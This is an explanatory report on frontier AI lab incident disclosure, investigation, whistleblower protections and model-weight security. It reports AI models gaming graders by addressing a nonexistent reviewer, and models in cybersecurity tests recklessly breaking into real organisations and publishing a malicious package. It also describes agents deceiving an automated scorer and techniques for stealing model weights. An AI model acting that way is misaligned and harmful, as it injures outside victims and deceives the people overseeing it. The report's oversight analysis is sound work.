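Anthropic asked its model Claude to review part of the risk report, then published Claude's criticisms and called them fair. One was that the company had removed all details of an incident that would have been among the most informative about how its models behave.

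Anthropic has caught some errors quickly. In February 2026, staff noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to please the grader. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training.

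### Break-ins that nobody noticed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open.

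In one case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents either.

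While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that the earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Before July, the company usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic found the first three cases because of a competitor's disclosure, and the fourth because it was preparing for an outside investigation. This is good evidence that sharing incidents helps other companies find their own. By contrast, United's near miss never prompted TWA to check for similar problems.

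### What the law requires labs to report

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on reporting AI incidents, but these mostly deal with serious harm.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
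| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, which the European Commission has had power to enforce on these models since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

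The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets firmer deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta has refused to sign the code.

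California's law can apply to a model that the company has never released. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The state exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

The deception clause in California's definition comes closest to a near-miss rule, because it applies even if no one was harmed. But it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies is arguable, because the agents did try to deceive an automated scorer, but it is less clear that this increased the risk of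 a catastrophe. Accidentally training on a model's reasoning or leaving a filter off for eleven months would not qualify.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. It included a critical failure of a company's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

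The EU's rules have a different gap. They apply to models that a company has put on the market, so they may not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack, so OpenAI could have had a duty to report that model's role. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, says American lawmakers face a corresponding problem with serious incidents during training and testing that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

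### Independent investigation

A company's first explanation of an incident can be wrong even when it is trying to be open. In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as mainly operational failures, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this account after a longer investigation. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It regrets making strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

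The company reached this view by restarting models from points during the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, carried on even when the investigators made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Another model had ended its attack by itself during the original incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

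*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for investigations of this kind because a harmful action does not prove that a model had harmful aims. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations, but in Anthropic's case a closer look made the behaviour seem worse.

METR proposed a standard procedure on 28 July. Companies would keep a log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it thoroughly. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask:

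- which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident
- whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances
- which parts of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause.

To answer these questions, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

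Air accident investigators have less opportunity to experiment, because they cannot repeat a flight many times with the same pilot, but they have much more authority. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the airlines and the FAA, and it can compel companies to provide evidence. Manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. It also examines managers' decisions, which METR's proposal treats mainly as background to the model's behaviour. An investigation like the NTSB's would try to establish why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July.

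OpenAI excluded those questions from the investigation it allowed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes this comparison to argue for a regulator that can compel companies to cooperate. Anthropic has since given METR better terms for investigating its four break-ins. The eight-week agreement can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But such investigations still need the company's consent, so a lab with something to hide can restrict what investigators see.

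### Would fear of lawsuits silence the labs?

Legal risk gives companies a reason to resist wider disclosure. OpenAI published a long technical report in August, and California sued it over the same incident in November. A lawyer at another lab might reasonably advise the company to write down less and publish only what the law requires. Engineers who expect their messages to appear in court may also stop raising doubts in writing, and the lab would then lose information it needs.

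Aviation deals with this problem by limiting how others can use a report, without excusing the conduct it describes. American law bars people who sue over a crash from using the NTSB's report as evidence, although they can still prove the facts with other evidence. The FAA usually does not fine an airline that promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. California keeps AI incident reports confidential but offers companies no comparable immunity.

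Companies also take a legal risk by staying silent. California has accused OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents, and a more candid company would be less exposed to that charge. The prospect of being sued does not always prevent disclosure, since Anthropic disclosed its break-ins even though the victims it reached had not noticed them.

An AI version of aviation's reporting system would have more trouble keeping reports anonymous. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier labs that readers could often guess which one a report came from. An independent body might have to keep the original reports private and publish only the lessons.

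Immunity for near misses could exclude cases where a lab has harmed someone, just as aviation's protection for individual reporters excludes accidents. Such a scheme would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it could have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, when the company knew of no victim who might sue.

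## What happens when employees of AI labs raise safety concerns?

The OpenAI employees who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 knew about a hazard that the public did not hear about until August. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model or tell that a lab has switched off a monitor. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI development is so technical and closely guarded that only people with internal access can see many of its risks.

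Whistleblowers usually tell their employer first. The appeal cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for information about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of those who received an award had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation. The figure covers only successful informants, so it doesn't show how many others gave up after the first attempt.

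### Why people keep quiet

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85 per cent could remember keeping a concern from their boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers, and many also thought speaking up would change nothing.

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies teams, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or question a superior without suffering for it. In her small study of hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units reported more medication errors, although she had expected them to make fewer. Their staff were apparently more willing to talk about mistakes, as Denmark's air traffic controllers were after 2001.

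A lab can discourage its staff from raising concerns without punishing anyone. When two OpenAI employees gave warnings about monitoring, executives responded by pointing to the release schedule, which gave other employees reason to think that further warnings would be useless. Lab employees also have unusually large sums at stake because much of their pay is in company shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

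Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Vox reported that the agreement lasted for life and that signatories could not reveal its existence. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who voiced no criticism was content or had signed the agreement.

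The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story and has since removed the policy. Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

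In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints in full. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

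The signatories' most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information after other channels have failed. This would leave each employee to judge when those channels had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later wrote to Sam Altman about the discrepancy between his public comments and reports of how OpenAI treated its staff.

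### Disputed dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies, and after a major security incident he shared it with the board. By his account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

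OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He says the alleged leak was a planning document that he shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true, since he might have broken a rule and been punished more harshly because of his security memo to the board. The warning he allegedly received over the memo matters more than the dismissal for judging OpenAI's safety culture, because a board cannot oversee security if staff get into trouble for telling it about weaknesses.

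In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues note that hardly anyone in such a position can prove retaliation.

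The most recent dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

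OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. It has not published the specific violations.

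Nobody outside the company can tell which side is right, but the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up either way. In a joint letter, the three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak" and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Employees who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed can't be sure how to avoid dismissal themselves, so the safest choice is to say less to auditors.

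### Leaving, and talking afterwards

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules in response. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Coxon could discuss the race to build powerful AI without revealing secrets, but an employee who wants to expose a faulty safeguard has a harder choice because doing so may require revealing them.

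Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her complaint is not about AI safety, but a Meta engineer who signed similar terms would have good reason to fear the same treatment for publicly raising safety concerns.

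An AI engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes this.

These cases show that a dispute is very hard to settle when the employer holds the evidence. They don't show how often labs punish people for raising concerns, because the public rarely hears about it when a manager listens and fixes the problem. The known cases are therefore probably worse than average.

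### What the labs' policies promise

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report a concern and how the company will protect them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, launched a campaign in 2025 to make AI companies publish theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies* listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral among those that had not. One company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, and OpenAI updated its whistleblowing policy in January 2026.

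The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' arrangements on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the other five scored above 1. The scores on some of the most important points differ widely:

| What the institute looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers contractors, former staff and others as well as employees | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
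| Covers breaches of the lab's safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lets anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for complaints about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| States that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protects responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
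| Checks for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures outcomes, such as retaliation and reporters' satisfaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may mean only that the institute found no information. Google's high scores may also be unreliable because the company has no public policy of this kind and the institute relied largely on the company's own survey answers. An employee deciding whether to report would need those promises in a document that binds the company.

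Who receives a report matters as much as what the policy covers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The article predates Anthropic's published policy, but the institute still gave OpenAI only 3 out of 10 this year on whether an impartial person or department receives reports.

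No lab publishes data on whether its whistleblowing system works. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen release annual whistleblowing statistics, so confidentiality does not rule out publishing such data. The institute suggests that labs also survey their staff anonymously and aim for at least 70 per cent to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Without such data, a policy can score well even if nobody trusts it enough to use it. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, four months before OpenAI dismissed the three safety employees.

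### Dangerous acts that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. California's general statute, for example, bars retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, according to LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). But a lab may not break any law when it tests a dangerous model with its monitors off, or restarts a test that has already gone wrong. Newer rules and proposals are meant to close this gap.

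| Rule | Who has protection | Which concerns qualify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
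| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a later version adds contractors | A violation of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. However, it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. An engineer outside the safety team should still be protected by California's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of SB 53, because the breach is illegal, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no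 law.

EU law protects more people, but only when they report breaches of law. This can include safety concerns, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is a breach. The EU's Code of Practice lists reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year as part of a healthy risk culture.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would protect anyone who reports a danger they reasonably believe is real, whether inside the company or to the government, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a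 separate proposal to override state AI laws for three years, so federal protection might replace California's instead of adding to it.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. By contrast, the Grassley bill's test of a "substantial and specific danger" has a long history in federal employment law, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Even so, the bill might not protect someone who reported the message board in May, when it looked more like a curiosity than a danger of that kind. Early signs of trouble are often too ambiguous for any of these laws to protect the people who report them, so those reports depend on the lab's own channels.

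### Keeping secrets while letting people speak

Labs have good reasons to demand confidentiality. An employee can give away an algorithmic insight in a short conversation, and a public description of a weak safeguard may help someone defeat it. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. AIWI replies that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets. That is a good argument for publishing the policies, but a whistleblower's report may still contain secrets.

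The same information can be both a company secret and a safety concern. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's model Astra and concerns about whether the company could still monitor the model. A competitor could profit from knowing the technique, but the public has a strong interest in knowing whether OpenAI can monitor its most capable model. The three dismissed employees deny being the article's source.

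A confidential channel to a regulator can let employees report dangers without revealing trade secrets to competitors. The employee gives the relevant logs to officials with technical training, who check them and question the company. American law already allows part of this. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A rule that also covered serious dangers would let an employee confidentially report a test that is reckless but legal.

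The regulator would need staff who can understand the evidence, and it would need the power to act in time. California lets covered employees report concerns to the attorney general, whose office can sue a lab but is not set up to judge whether a training run is safe. An outside auditor can supply some of that expertise if its contract states what employees may tell the auditor. Anthropic's latest agreement with METR lets staff share confidential information, and similar written terms might have prevented the dispute over what Korbak was allowed to say.

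Regulators can also ignore a warning, so the EU directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. This gives the lab and the regulator a reason to respond to the first report, and if they do, the lab can keep its secrets.

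## How much security would it take to protect a frontier model from theft?

A lab that handles its employees' warnings well can still have its model stolen. How much protection the model needs depends mainly on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a scale that Anthropic and others use to measure that protection.

RAND concentrated on weights because almost everything a lab spends on training goes into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure of the network) to run the model, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

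### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. An attacker might exploit out-of-date software, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. Spies can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

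Good protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, because a thief needs only one route that works. RAND therefore groups its defences by the attacker they should stop. It defines five classes of attacker by their staff, time and budget, and sets a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Restricted access, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
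| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard even for authorised staff, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use, a ban on unauthorised devices |
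| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, extremely reliable hardware and software suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. At SL3, the security team has to assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4, it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it needs the authority to put security ahead of other departments' wishes. At SL5, security comes first even when an important system has broken down and engineers want to connect a device to repair it.

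RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra layers help only if the same cause would not make them all fail together.

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND asked its experts to rate the chance that an operation by each class of attacker would succeed with each method against an average technology company. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. Reflecting this doubt, RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

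Publicly known attacks are also a poor guide to what states can do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Slowing a thief down

Model weights are far larger than most secrets, and defenders can use this. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a cap on the total data that can leave the servers running a model. If the cap is enforced from outside those servers, it still works after an attacker has taken full control of them.

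Take a model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits per second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

The lower cap gives staff three months to notice the theft instead of a day, and it limits how much a thief can copy while they respond. OpenAI's responders needed five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents on 19 July. In that time, a thief could copy a quarter of this model at 100 megabits per second, but only a quarter of one per cent at 1 megabit per second. RAND warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate networks.

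A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) designed compression for theft, which can be slow to undo because the thief has plenty of time afterwards, and showed that it could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. At 1 megabit per second, this cuts the 93 days to about six days with 16-fold compression, or 22 hours with 100-fold. Hundredfold compression therefore cancels the benefit of lowering the cap a hundredfold. RAND had advised labs to assume that a model's effective size was at least ten times smaller than its actual size, but a tenfold margin would not be enough against this compression.

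A lab also can't set the cap on outgoing data too low, because its answers to customers leave through the same connection. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on LessWrong, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day. Sending that takes about 93 megabits per second on average, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would shut down the service. Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap.

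A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* pointed out that a thief could not use the whole connection unnoticed, because every customer's request would fail. The practical danger is that a thief could use the spare capacity a lab keeps for busy periods, or hide pieces of the weights in what look like normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could really have produced the answers leaving a server. A thief would then have to send data very slowly or risk detection. The paper estimates that such checks could slow theft at least a hundredfold, giving defenders months or years to respond instead of days.

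A cap on output is easier to use on research computers, which do not serve customers. RAND suggests a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits total output to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Copying a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 100 years without compression, and more than a year even with hundredfold compression. RAND also mentions giving up to 50 approved accounts 1 gigabyte a month each. The limit that matters is the total across accounts, because an attacker who controlled all 50 could copy the model in 20 months without compression.

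RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were incredibly useful and cheap, others that they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group for isolated research servers, but less so for servers with millions of customers, where the cap has to work alongside other checks.

A cap on network traffic, however strict, doesn't stop a thief who carries out a storage drive or finds another copy of the weights on a server without a cap. It also doesn't stop competitors from training their own model on the answers they receive as customers, stop an intruder from misusing the model on the lab's own computers, or protect secrets small enough to remember.

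### Protecting what people know

Researchers can explain some of the most valuable algorithmic insights in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these secrets, drawing on consultations with 20 experts. For example, it says the attention mechanism, the central idea in the networks behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

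A leak of training methods can be very valuable to a rival. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. Stolen weights are useful immediately but provide only one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the rival builds afterwards, if it has the engineers, data and chips to use it.

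Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to acquire insights. They took 38 from the earlier framework, sometimes with changes, and added six:

- recruiting or questioning former employees
- coaxing information out of current staff in conversation
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

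The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat. Employees can accidentally reveal a method at a conference or over dinner, and technical controls cannot prevent this. Even amateurs can exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because this depends more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A lab's own AI tools are a newer problem, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to an employee on another team.

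A lab cannot gather its insights in one place as it can its weights, so the main defence is to limit how much any one person or system can reveal. The lab divides its secrets into compartments and gives people access only to those they need. At the second level of protection for insights, staff do this informally, by telling only the relevant team. The third level adds written access lists, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of information that passes between compartments. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read another's files. If a foreign state plants a spy among the staff, the spy should learn the secrets of only one area.

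The fifth level goes further and bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in AI research, which often requires combining ideas from different areas. A researcher who suspects that a new training method would work well with another team's data could not simply ask that team.

Other restrictions at the top two levels would also slow research:

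- At the fourth level, staff work in rooms without wireless internet or outside devices, and cannot use AI coding assistants that run on computers elsewhere. They need approval for publications, follow strict rules on foreign travel and report personal relationships. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations.
- At the fifth, nobody works remotely on protected insights. Staff need a government security clearance or something equivalent, and the lab may provide living quarters on site.

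The experts with a background in cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen most often.

### What the labs claim

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' safety frameworks and found commitments to protect model weights in all but one, that of the South Korean internet company Naver. These commitments can be vague. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" while it develops a model with a High level of dangerous capability. OpenAI began rewriting that version in August 2026.

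Anthropic is more specific about which attackers it expects to stop. In May 2025, it adopted protections called ASL-3, designed to keep weights from attackers who do not work for a state. They include limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. The policy in force at the time also did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 is therefore less demanding than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop even a senior member of the research team.

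In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI models would search for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of the items on an internal list of security improvements, and it recently added the physical security of its data centres to this work.

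Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once models can either replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard on its own, for the same competitive reasons that led it to drop its promise to pause.

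Even SL4 may be too low for Anthropic's stated purpose. The company wants to ensure that stealing a model that automates research would not make anyone, including groups backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND's SL4 covers most standard state operations but not the few that a top state treats as a priority, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious priority. For such models, Anthropic also recommends controls on malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

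These are the companies' own statements. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether it followed its procedures. It must also let outsiders review a risk report when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Those reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and the information it withheld, but the policy does not require them to try to steal a model.

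Penetration testers attempt thefts, and RAND's security levels include outside testing from SL2 upwards. Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible. But a lab could publish who tested its security, which kinds of attacker they imitated and whether the testers reached the weights, without revealing the weaknesses they found. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from a security level the lab assigned itself.

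### Can a company reach SL5 alone?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Banks keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it, and RAND recommended developing something similar for model weights. A commercial model also has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not think standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

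RAND expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about insights. A company cannot grant security clearances, and it may need government cooperation to build and accredit secure facilities. Getting clearances and setting up these facilities can each take years.

Anthropic has tested part of this by building small, isolated prototypes of its main systems under extreme security. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the project's first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more basic improvements. By October, it had run some of its work in these prototypes to find out how much productivity it would lose. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the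 near future.

This is modest evidence that a company can isolate its networks without waiting for a government. But Anthropic put little work into matching physical security for the prototypes, which did not have to keep thousands of employees productive. The experiment also cannot show whether the company could detect a foreign spy on its staff or a tampered chip, and a government's information would help most with those problems.

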